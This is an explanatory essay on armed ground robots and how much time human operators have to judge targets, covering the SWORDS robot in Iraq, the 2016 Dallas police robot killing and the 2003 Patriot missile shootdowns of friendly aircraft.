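# Weaponised ground robots and the time left for human judgement: autonomous targeting since the Iraq war

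## Armed robots, firing decisions and the time a human has to judge

Armed ground robots are uncrewed land vehicles that carry weapons. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, and a soldier steers them remotely with a screen and a hand controller. Singer's *In the Loop?* (2009) reports that the United States went into Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots and had about 12,000 by January 2009. Very few of those carried guns. Armies now want more weapons on such vehicles and more software to control the weapons. On 1 October 2026, the acting Secretary of the US Army told the service to speed up the fielding of combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (artillery, rockets and missiles) by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

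Critics of armed robots worry that if software does more of the work of finding and shooting at targets, people may have too little time to oversee it. The counterargument is that software does the mechanical parts of the job quickly and so leaves a person more time for the hard part. Both claims can be true, sometimes of the same weapon, depending on which part of the work the machine does.

### What the robot carries, who drives it, who picks the target

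People often run together three questions about a ground robot: what it carries, who drives it, and who selects and fires at the target.

A ground robot may carry a camera, a mechanical arm or a gun. A bomb-disposal robot has cameras and an arm but no gun, so it raises no question about targeting, however well it drives itself. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover unarmed vehicles.

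Whether a robot can drive itself is a separate question from whether it can fire without a human. A robot could cross a field on its own and still be unable to fire until a soldier pressed a button. Software can also help find targets on a robot that a person drives. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes ground robots that people mostly still operate by radio or fibre-optic cable, while software increasingly does particular jobs such as highlighting enemy positions.

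How much control a person has over a killing depends on who selects the target and who fires, not on what the machine looks like. A News, reporting on the Geneva arms talks of November 2026, points out that autonomous weapons are named for what they do. Most cases fall into one of four arrangements.

In remote operation, a person drives the robot, aims and fires through a radio, satellite or cable link. SWORDS, the armed robot that the US Army sent to Iraq, worked this way.

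Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, though software may find them, track them and time the shot. This is usually described as keeping the human "in the loop". The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme planned for two people to supervise a team of ten ground robots in this way and delegate more and more tasks to them. According to Singer, the robots would still need human permission to fire.

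A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person, described as "on the loop", watches and can stop it. A ground-based example is C-RAM, a gun system that American forces set up in Iraq and Afghanistan against incoming rockets and mortar bombs. It shoots them down without human command, while its crew watches and can halt the gun if something is wrong.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. The crudest and oldest example is the land mine, which Confederate forces laid in the American Civil War. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* classes mines as "off the loop", since nobody confirms the detonation and nobody can abort it. The example is debatable, because American policy excludes mines and a pressure plate hardly "selects" anything in the way that a camera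 with recognition software does. But it shows that the person responsible for an autonomous weapon makes the last judgement before any victim is in sight.

These categories overlap. Under the American definition, a supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, because it too can select and engage targets without further input once it is on. An army can also use the same machine in more than one category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. A change of settings and orders could move the drone from one category to the other without an outside observer seeing any difference.

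### The steps of a firing decision

A decision to shoot looks like a single act, but it has at least six steps:

1. Detect: a sensor or a person notices that something is there.
2. Identify: a person or a program works out what it is (a rifleman, a farmer, a dog).
3. Judge lawfulness: a person asks whether the rules of war allow an attack on it, here and now.
4. Authorise: someone with the authority to do so gives the order.
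5. Fire.
6. Stop: someone calls the attack off, before the shot or between shots, because the picture has changed.

In remote operation, a person carries out nearly all of the targeting sequence. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect and track a target and suggest an identification. A supervised weapon carries out the whole sequence up to the shot, but a person can stop it.

Judging whether an attack is lawful means applying three rules. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible care to spare civilians, which includes checking what the target is and calling off the attack if the target is the wrong one.

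McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, points out that the law places the duty of precaution on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack", and that autonomous control displaces some of the personnel expected in those roles under the law. Because the duty covers planning, it arguably applies to an officer's decision to put one operator in charge of ten robots, even if the officer makes that decision hours before anyone walks into view.

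The word "feasible" also matters, because the care a person can take depends on how much time they have. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who at first looks like a hostile target. With a few more seconds and a wider view, even someone without great expertise might see that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.

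### The decision window

The decision window is the time between the moment a person can first judge a possible target and the last moment at which that judgement can change whether the weapon fires. For a threat that comes straight in at a steady speed, its length is:

W = (D − r)/v − t

D is the distance at which the defenders see the threat, r is the distance at which they must stop it, v is its speed, and t is the time that sensing, link delay and aiming take. This is a simple illustration with invented round numbers, and real threats move less regularly.

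Suppose a camera detects a man 400 metres from a guarded gate, running towards it at 5 metres per second. If he is an attacker, the guards must stop him at 100 metres, which he will reach in 60 seconds. If sensing, link delay and aiming take 5 seconds, the operator has 55 seconds to judge him, long enough to look twice, try a loudspeaker and ask a colleague. A drone on the same path at 30 metres per second would cover the 300 metres in 10 seconds, leaving the operator 5 seconds to judge it.

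An operator who faces decisions from four robots at once has about a quarter of the time for each. The Future Combat Systems plan worked out at five robots per person, which would leave 11 seconds for the runner and 1 for the drone. Even these figures are generous, because they assume that people lose no time switching between screens. Singer reports that operators performed about 50 per cent worse on average when controlling two drones instead of one, and that a NATO study called the goal of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". Those findings are from 2009 or earlier, and better software may have eased the load since, but operators must still divide their time among the robots.

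Suppose next that software takes over the sensing and the aiming, so that t falls from 5 seconds to 1.

| Arrangement | Runner at 5 m/s | Drone at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| t = 5 s, one robot | 55 s | 5 s |
| t = 5 s, four robots at once | 13.75 s each | 1.25 s each |
| t = 1 s, one robot | 59 s | 9 s |
| t = 1 s, two robots at once | 29.5 s each | 4.5 s each |

With one robot, automation by itself gives the operator more time to judge, and against the drone it nearly doubles that time. The gain is limited because t cannot fall below zero. However fast the aiming, the operator has at most 60 seconds for the runner and 10 for the drone.

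The gain disappears once somebody spends it. Give the same operator a second robot and each decision gets less time than before the software arrived, as the last row shows. In general, if the software saves s seconds and the operator handles N simultaneous decisions, each one gets (W + s)/N, which beats the old window only when N is smaller than 1 + s/W. For the drone that limit is 1.8 and for the runner it is about 1.07, so in neither case can the operator take on even one more robot without losing time. (If the alarms seldom coincide, one person can watch several robots and lose little. That is the best argument for the arrangement, though it is weakest during an attack from several sides.)

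A faster tempo has the same effect. A commander pleased with the quick new gun might order crews to resolve every contact within 10 seconds of sighting it. The runner still needs a minute to reach the line, but with t at 1 second, the operator has 9 seconds to judge him instead of 59.

Sometimes the speed of the threat, rather than any choice by the defenders, makes the window short. A rocket or mortar bomb at an assumed 200 metres per second would cross the 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. With t at 5 seconds, W is minus 3.5 seconds, so no person could decide in time, and the defenders have either an automatic gun or no defence. This argument for C-RAM is strong, especially because the system targets objects rather than people.

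D can overstate the time available, because a camera may show a human shape at 400 metres, before anyone can tell whether the person is armed. If that only becomes clear at 150 metres, the time left to judge the runner is (150 − 100)/5 − 5, or 5 seconds, the same as for the drone. Better optics therefore give a human more time to judge, as does software that recognises a rifle from further away, provided it is right.

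Sometimes a human has little time to decide because the target may escape, rather than because soldiers are in immediate danger. Singer describes "counter-sniper" equipment that some robot makers had added to their machines, which automatically tracks anyone who shoots and points a laser at him. An American officer pointed out to Singer that a machine able to hit a man with a laser could hit him with a bullet. If a human takes a few seconds to decide whether to fire back, the sniper may reach cover. He could kill someone later, but that risk is a weaker reason to take the decision away from a person than the risk that an attacking drone will kill a comrade while an operator decides how to respond.

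Putting the gun on the robot can also save time, without any autonomy in targeting. Singer cites US Army research from 2004 in which armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response did much better than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere.

### From deciding to fire to vetoing a shot

If time runs out before the person has decided, the outcome depends on how the designers set up human control. Sharkey sets out five levels of it. At the highest, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, a program selects a target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, a program selects a target and a human has "restricted time to veto". At the fifth, a program selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who adapted the scale, describe the veto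 level as one where a program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it and abort the attack.

Replacing the operator's approval with a veto may change very little on the screen, but it reverses what happens when the operator does not respond. If the weapon needs approval and the operator is still in doubt when time runs out, it does not fire, and the likely mistake is that an attacker gets through. If the operator can only veto, the weapon fires and may kill a farmer by mistake. This might seldom matter when the operator has 55 seconds, but with 1.25 seconds the operator will usually not respond in time, so whoever set the default will in effect have made most of the decisions.

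The supervisor can also have less time to veto a shot than W, the most the situation permits, because the software's designers choose how long the program waits before firing. If it fires 3 seconds after alerting the supervisor, the supervisor has only those 3 seconds to stop it, even if the runner is still a minute away.

Supporters of the veto make the good practical point that a robot that needs approval to fire is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. Singer found officers who disliked the idea of removing the human but wanted an exception for a robot cut off from its operator. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but, as RAND notes, it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can sever it. The exception is a problem because a supervisor's veto also travels over the radio link, so jamming would leave the weapon able to shoot and the supervisor unable to stop it. In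 2006 a Pentagon safety group discussed a compromise that would let autonomous systems destroy hostile weapons but not suspected combatants. Singer commented that they could then shoot at tanks and jeeps, just not the people in them. The compromise works for a mortar bomb in flight but not for anything with a crew.

Without any change to the machine, people who must approve its shots can come to act as if they only had a veto. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis air-defence system was in its least autonomous mode, so the crew had to authorise the shot. The display marked the aircraft as an enemy fighter, and none of the 18 people on the command crew challenged the label, although other data pointed to a civilian flight. Singer concludes that the crew had only a veto in practice. Formally they had more, because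 the missiles needed their permission, but they behaved as though the machine's answer stood unless somebody objected. Singer may also blame the computer too much, because the US Navy's investigation put more weight on how the crew misread correct data under stress.

Before armed robots reached Iraq, the retired army colonel Thomas Adams argued that war was leaving "human space", the battlefield that human senses can take in. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Adams (2001) expected weapons to become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. Humans would supervise and step in if the system malfunctioned. He did not welcome this, but he thought it was probably unavoidable. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published later by Marine Corps University, goes further and discusses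 a "hyperwar" in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent.

So far Adams has been right about defence against rockets and mortar bombs, but at best early about ground robots. When he wrote, a US Senate committee wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed within fifteen years. That date passed about a decade ago, and in April 2026 RAND still described most ground robots as remotely operated, largely because rough terrain and jammed radios are hard problems. His argument also treats speed as beyond an army's control. That is partly true, because an enemy can send faster threats, but somebody on the army's own side decides how many robots each operator handles, the tempo, and what happens by default when time runs out. The later campaign for "meaningful human control", which demands that people have enough information, time and power to decide on each attack, rests on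 the belief that governments can change those decisions.

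## From bomb-disposal robot to armed robot in Iraq: TALON and SWORDS

Most of the ground robots that American forces took to Iraq and Afghanistan were there to deal with roadside bombs. Two of the most common were TALON, a tracked machine from the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller (part of the British firm QinetiQ), and PackBot, from iRobot. In *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Lieutenant Colonel Shay (2010) writes that both weighed 50 to 100 pounds and had a top speed of about six miles an hour. Each needed one soldier to drive it.

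If a patrol saw something suspicious beside a road, a bomb-disposal team could send the robot to inspect it with cameras and pull it apart with a mechanical arm. In *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006), Sergeant Jason Mero, who had used a TALON in Iraq, said the operator could be up to half a mile away. The robot also scouted the area first, in case somebody was waiting to set off the bomb when a soldier came close. One TALON in Baghdad, which its operator called Gordon, kept working after two bombs went off near it, then took seven bullets in a firefight. It returned from repair three days later, but a booby trap at a garden gate destroyed it soon afterwards.

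MARCbot (multifunction, agile, remote-controlled robot) was smaller and cheaper. It looked like a toy truck with a camera on a mast, and soldiers used it to look under cars and into places where a bomb or a gunman might be.

The military's use of ground robots grew quickly. Duane Gotvald was deputy manager of the office that bought and repaired them for the Army and the Marine Corps. He told AFCEA (*U.S. Robots Surge Onto the Battlefield*) that the Pentagon asked for 162 robots in 2004, his office had fielded 1,800 by 2005, and more than 5,000 were in Iraq and Afghanistan by about 2008. By September 2010, about 8,000 had been used there, on more than 125,000 missions. Singer's figure of 12,000 in Iraq by January 2009 looks high beside these, though he may have counted differently.

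Counts of the bombs they dealt with are less reliable. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* lists over 11,000 bomb "situations" that ground robots had responded to by October 2006. Its successor, the *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, gives over 15,000 bombs detected or neutralised by October 2008, but a later official figure, for American bomb-disposal teams up to 2010, is lower, at 11,000. The three figures probably count different things, so none is safe to quote alone. Almost none of the robots carried a gun, but they clearly did a great deal of dangerous work that soldiers would otherwise have done by hand.

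### A machine gun on a TALON

In 2004 the US Army issued an urgent request for an armed version of TALON. Engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey worked with Foster-Miller on SWORDS, short for Special Weapons Observation Remote Direct-Action System (the Army and the press spelled out the acronym in several ways). In the *National Defense* article *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, Magnuson describes it as a combination of two existing products, a TALON and a standard M249 light machine gun. An Army engineer told Gilmore that the mount could also take other weapons, including an M16 rifle, a heavier machine gun, grenade launchers and rockets.

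According to The New Babylon Times' *Armed robots to go to war in Iraq* (2007), the soldier watched video from the robot on a screen and drove the robot with a joystick attached to a modified laptop. The laptop also had a "kill button" to shut the robot down. The robot could work about a mile away, and its gun was meant to fire only on the soldier's command.

Making sure of that took up much of the programme. Earlier TALONs had sometimes spun out of control, and a weak signal could delay an order by up to eight seconds, according to a news report that jjwiseman (2007) copied onto a blog. The engineers made the robot discard any order that did not arrive promptly. They also added a three-part arming procedure, with physical and electronic safeties, that the operator had to complete before firing. Michael Zecca, the Army's programme officer, said that a kill switch now let them "kill the unit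 if it goes crazy".

In January 2005 an official at Picatinny said that his team had hit the bull's-eye with all 70 shots it fired, according to a news story reproduced in passiveconsumer's *more reliable source on robo warriors* (2005). The weapon in that test was a Vietnam-era rocket launcher on a SWORDS, not the machine gun that later went to Iraq. Even for the launcher, 70 hits out of 70 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Firing at a stationary target on a range also tests only whether the weapon hits what the operator points it at, while in a street the operator has to work out what to point it at through a camera.

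The schedule slipped by about two years. In the same month, January 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that the Army would send 18 of the robots that March or April. Two years of safety testing followed instead, which Zecca admitted had "been a struggle". Foster-Miller dates the safety certification to 2006. Three robots went to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, south of Baghdad, in 2007. Sources differ over the month, but the robots probably arrived in April and received the Army's formal approval for combat in June, as reported that summer in the news story *Rifle toting robots go into battles in Iraq*.

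### What moved, and when

The early news from Iraq sounded good. That summer, Zecca said soldiers had used the robots for reconnaissance and street patrols, and that he knew of no shots fired. In October, StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) reported that the brigade's commander had asked for twenty more, but noted that nobody had yet reported how the first three had performed.

By spring 2008, the armed robots were stuck in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, who ran the TALON business at Foster-Miller, told Magnuson in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior Army leaders had not been comfortable sending them on combat missions. Quinn asked why the gun should not be put on a tripod if a mobile weapon could not move.

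Then Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, took a question about SWORDS at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh. *Popular Mechanics* quoted him as saying that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move" and concluded that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. The magazine also quoted him as saying that it can take 10 or 20 years to try again after something really bad happens.

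Other outlets went further. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008), published on 11 April, reported that the robot had apparently tried to train its machine gun on American soldiers. The article is partly a joke and refers to traitorous droids, but its headline and central claim were easy to repeat as serious news. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* also suggested that the gun had pointed at friendly troops. Neither article offered any evidence for this beyond Fahey's remark, and Fahey had not said where the gun pointed.

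The correction came within days, when Fahey told Danger Room by email that SWORDS was "still deployed" (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend. She said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the 2006 certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, after which the company duplicated the wiring on every circuit and double-soldered the connections. In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, until it shut off its overheating motor and slid backwards down the hill.

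*Popular Mechanics* then backed down on two points in a clarification, which opswarfare (2008) reprinted with some scepticism in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?*. The magazine said that Fahey had given no date for the movement, so it could have happened before the robots reached Iraq, and that his remark about 10 or 20 years was a warning about the effect of a serious accident, not a description of one that had happened. The second point is convincing because Magnuson quoted the same talk at greater length, and there the remark begins with "If something goes wrong". Magnuson also reports Fahey saying that the gun never fired by itself, but that "everybody lost confidence in it".

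The robots stayed in Iraq, and nobody has produced evidence that one aimed at an American soldier there. It is less clear which movement frightened the Army. Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that it happened at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq, and that the chassis moved rather than the gun. The accounts of the movement may both be right, since a gun on a small tracked robot swings round whenever the tracks turn. The date is harder to reconcile. Either the demonstration took place in 2007 and Black's list was incomplete, or it took place before the certification and the column has the timing slightly wrong. Neither account is fully reliable, because Black was defending a product and Magnuson was looking back after many years.

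The Army's statement did not settle the question. Gotvald told *Popular Mechanics*, in a passage Shay quotes, that the three robots were in Iraq for surveillance and guard duty and that nobody had used the machine gun in combat. He also said that "some technical issues still remain", without specifying them, and that the project had no funding. Guard duty fits the sandbags better than the street patrols Zecca mentioned earlier.

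### Eighty robots that never arrived

The Army had authorised 80 robots beyond the three in Iraq under its urgent request, but according to Magnuson the office responsible for buying them never sought the money. In an interview excerpted in columbiamilitary's *Robot Soldiers* (2007), Zecca said he was ready to send more, "but we don't have the money." He expected funding to follow once the robots got into firefights, but they never did.

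Quinn described a circular problem. The Army had no tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop any until units had enough robots to train with. A commander who received three unfamiliar machines about which there were doubts had good reason to put them behind sandbags. Critics also pointed out in *Gun-toting robots* that a child with a baseball bat could defeat a SWORDS, or that someone could throw a blanket over it, or load it and its machine gun into a truck and drive away.

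Foster-Miller built a successor, MAARS (Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System), with a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. According to a later AFCEA article, the company's engineers designed MAARS for combat from the start, whereas SWORDS had been a bomb-disposal robot with a gun added. MAARS performed well in a mock village at Fort Benning in Georgia in 2010. But when Magnuson looked back several years later, the US military had no armed ground robots in its inventory, and neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had a funded programme to buy them.

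A lack of money and tactics seems to have been at least as important in ending the idea of an armed ground robot as the gun's one unintended movement, though coverage in 2008 encouraged people to blame the movement alone. The Army could have paid for further safety work if it had badly wanted the weapon, but in 2007 ground robots were already saving lives without guns.

### The argument against arming them

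Shay thought that grounding SWORDS was wise whatever the reason, and she argued that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan should not use armed ground robots at all. Her argument was about remotely operated weapons. She left out robots that choose their own targets because she thought they were too far off to matter in the following few years.

Her first objection is that a robot makes it harder to tell fighters from civilians. A soldier in a doorway can use all five senses, while an operator has a camera with a narrow view and perhaps a microphone. The usual reply is that the operator can wait before firing, because only the robot is at risk. A soldier who sees a man in a dark room reach for something may have to fire before knowing what it is.

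Shay gives a good answer to this by pointing out that concrete and steel weaken the radio signal so much that in a town the operator had to be within a few dozen yards of the robot. Operators therefore had to watch the screen and their own surroundings at once, and might be in danger themselves. This weakens the claim that the operator is calm and has time to spare, but does not refute it, since a soldier behind a wall is still safer than one going through a door. The Army could have tested how far the extra time makes up for the poorer view, but did not do so with its three robots, which were behind sandbags.

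She also thought that armed robots would defeat the purpose of the war. American strategy depended on winning the population's trust, and a family who saw a machine gun on tracks driven into their home would conclude that the Americans valued their own safety above the lives of the people inside. Her objection is hard to dispute for house searches, but it has less force at a checkpoint or the perimeter of a base, where no one has to enter a home. SWORDS ended up doing roughly that kind of guard duty.

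Lastly, Shay argues that soldiers are permitted to inflict harm partly because they accept the risk of suffering it, and that it is wrong to shift that risk onto civilians. She also worried about the people who would operate the robots. In a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, only about 40 per cent agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about 10 per cent admitted to mistreating them or damaging their property. Shay inferred that a weapon that puts more distance between soldiers and their victims would make abuse easier. The figures are alarming, but the survey did not compare robot operators with riflemen, and everyone surveyed already had a rifle. It gives reason to worry about how soldiers treat civilians, but it is only weak evidence that armed robots would make that treatment worse.

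Supporters compared armed ground robots with the Predator, an armed drone American forces were already using. Shay replied that a Predator can reach targets in remote mountains where there are no soldiers, but a ground robot works where soldiers already are, so they don't have to use it. That seems too quick, because even if soldiers are near the building, somebody still has to go through the door first, and Zecca and his colleagues wanted the robot for that job.

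### Where an unarmed robot becomes an armed one

Shay defines a "lethally-armed" robot as one with a part designed to kill, such as a rifle or a grenade launcher. She deliberately excludes bomb-disposal robots, even though some of their equipment could injure or kill someone. This definition works well for TALON and SWORDS, but less well for two other cases.

In *Wired for War* (2009), Singer reports that a unit of American soldiers in Iraq strapped Claymore mines to their MARCbots. A Claymore sprays steel balls in one direction when a soldier sets it off. When the soldiers suspected that an insurgent was hiding in an alley, they sent in a robot. If its camera showed someone lying in wait, they detonated the mine, which also destroyed the robot. Singer calls the MARCbot the first ground robot to draw blood in Iraq. The story rests largely on his reporting, and he gives no date or body count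 to check.

*Armed Robots Pushed to Police* (Shachtman, 2007) reported that Foster-Miller was already marketing an armed version of the TALON to American police forces in August 2007. A Massachusetts state trooper told Shachtman that his force had tried out a shotgun mount but never used it on duty. When American police did kill someone with a robot, they used an improvised weapon.

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and took cover inside a college building. Negotiations failed after about two hours. Police then attached roughly a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the arm of a Remotec Andros bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the charge, killing him. David Brown, the police chief, said the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. He later said his team had worked out the plan in 15 or 20 minutes.

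| | Built for | What it carried | Who set it off | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALON | Bomb disposal | Cameras and an arm | Nobody, unless destroying a bomb | Bombs |
| SWORDS | Bomb disposal, then modified | Machine gun | Soldier, by remote control | People (never fired at any) |
| MARCbot with a mine | Looking for bombs and gunmen | Claymore | Soldier | People |
| Dallas robot | Bomb disposal | C-4 | Police | One gunman |

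TALON and SWORDS share a hull, so the hull does not show whether a robot is a weapon. A count of "armed robots" based on appearance would have included three in Iraq and left out thousands of other machines, any of which a resourceful unit could have armed in an afternoon.

Payload is a better test of whether a robot is armed, and by that test SWORDS and the MARCbot are. The test is harder to apply to the robot that police used in Dallas. Bomb-disposal teams use explosive charges to destroy bombs, so a robot with C-4 on its arm may be doing exactly the job its makers intended. The charge became a weapon against a person only when the police decided where to send the robot.

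Having a firing circuit does not make a robot an anti-personnel weapon, because a bomb-disposal robot may also need one to detonate a charge. Engineers can inspect the circuit, as they did with SWORDS, but it matters mainly for safety, because the weapon must fire when the operator commands it and at no other time.

The remaining test is use, which counts a robot as armed when somebody sends it to harm people with what it is carrying. This gives the right answer in all four cases and is the sensible test for deciding who is responsible for a death. However, it comes too late for anyone who wants to check a weapon in advance. Certifying a gun mount, as an army could in 2006, does not cover a police team that decides during a standoff to use its robot as a weapon.

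SWORDS went through two years of safety testing and never fired at anyone. The two improvised weapons had no comparable testing programme, and at least one of them killed someone. Rules that apply only to machines built as weapons would have covered SWORDS but not the other two.

Dallas also shows that a killing by robot need not be rushed. The police had time to negotiate, think of the plan and argue about it, and they could have called it off at any point before the detonation. Critics asked whether the police should have waited, or perhaps sent the robot in with tear gas instead. Brown's defenders answer that waiting was dangerous too, because Johnson had already killed five officers, was still threatening to kill more and claimed to have planted bombs. The two sides disagree about whether the killing was necessary, but nobody disputes that people chose the target and decided when to act.

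### A slow link and a gun that might not obey

People would also have made every decision to fire a SWORDS robot's weapon. Each robot had its own operator, and no software would fire if that soldier took too long.

With the old eight-second delay, the guard judging the runner in the earlier example would have 47 seconds instead of 55, a loss that would not be disastrous in most cases. A worse problem is that the shot would come 8 seconds after the judgement that justified it. By then the runner would have covered another 40 metres and may have dropped his weapon, or a child may have walked into the line of fire. Discarding late orders was therefore the right choice for a gun, because a bad radio link then kept it from firing. But if the link fails while the robot is already firing, discarding an order to cease fire could be fatal, so the gun has to stop by itself whenever it loses contact.

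A bad solder joint can make the gun swing towards a man without an order, even after the operator has studied him for a full minute and correctly decided to leave him alone. The arming steps should prevent a shot if the weapon is not armed. If it is armed during a fight, the operator has only the time between the first twitch and a possible burst of fire to notice the movement and press the kill button. Giving the operator longer to think about targets does not lengthen that interval. Foster-Miller addressed the fault by adding a second wire to every circuit.

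## The Patriot missile shootdowns in Iraq, 2003

Four years before SWORDS reached Iraq, the US Army went to war there with Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system that it first fielded in 1984. Patriot's software classifies targets, and in one mode the system launches missiles at them unless somebody intervenes. It is not a robot in the usual sense, since its radar, launchers and control van stay where soldiers park them. In the spring of 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Several inquiries followed, which makes these the best-documented cases from the Iraq war of people who had very little time to judge a target that a machine had picked out.

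### How Patriot classifies a target and fires

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van, where two people run the engagement. The battery normally has voice and data links to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries.

The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". The software compares the track's flight path and other features with stored criteria for different kinds of threat. It also checks for a reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted reply, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The operators see only a symbol that shows how the software has classified the aircraft.

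John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Switching to automatic mode therefore changes the operator's role from approving engagements to vetoing them, with few other chances to influence them.

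Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle every step. The Army left that war very confident in the system, perhaps too confident. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but congressional auditors later credited Patriot with no more than four of 47 Scuds.

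### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Patriot's mission in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Late on 22 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. They launched a missile, which killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Rhys Williams instantly.

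*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the RAF Board of Inquiry found eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a bomber coming in to land. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the Mode 1 IFF codes, but these would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

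The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that software was in charge.

The Board found that the crew had "about one minute" to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. It matters because a minute, about as long as the guard has to judge the running man in the earlier example, is long enough to radio the neighbouring battery, and ten seconds is too short.

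Waiting might have saved the Tornado. The Board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting might also have killed the crew if the symbol had been right.

It is unclear whether a person ordered the shot. The Board writes that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley's account implies that the system was in automatic mode and would have fired unless the crew stopped it. US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the official news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reported that a coroner called Williams's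 death "entirely avoidable" two years later.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone readied a launcher. This put a person back into the sequence, but because the software was still in automatic mode, an order to ready a launcher could have the effect of an order to fire.

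On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over Iraq. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre classified the track the same way. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. According to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

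The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired once a launcher was ready.

The Washington Post reported that the centre had ordered the launch. According to the same summary as quoted by NBC News, however, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles "were launched", and somebody had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's version better, so it is quite possible that nobody meant to fire at that moment.

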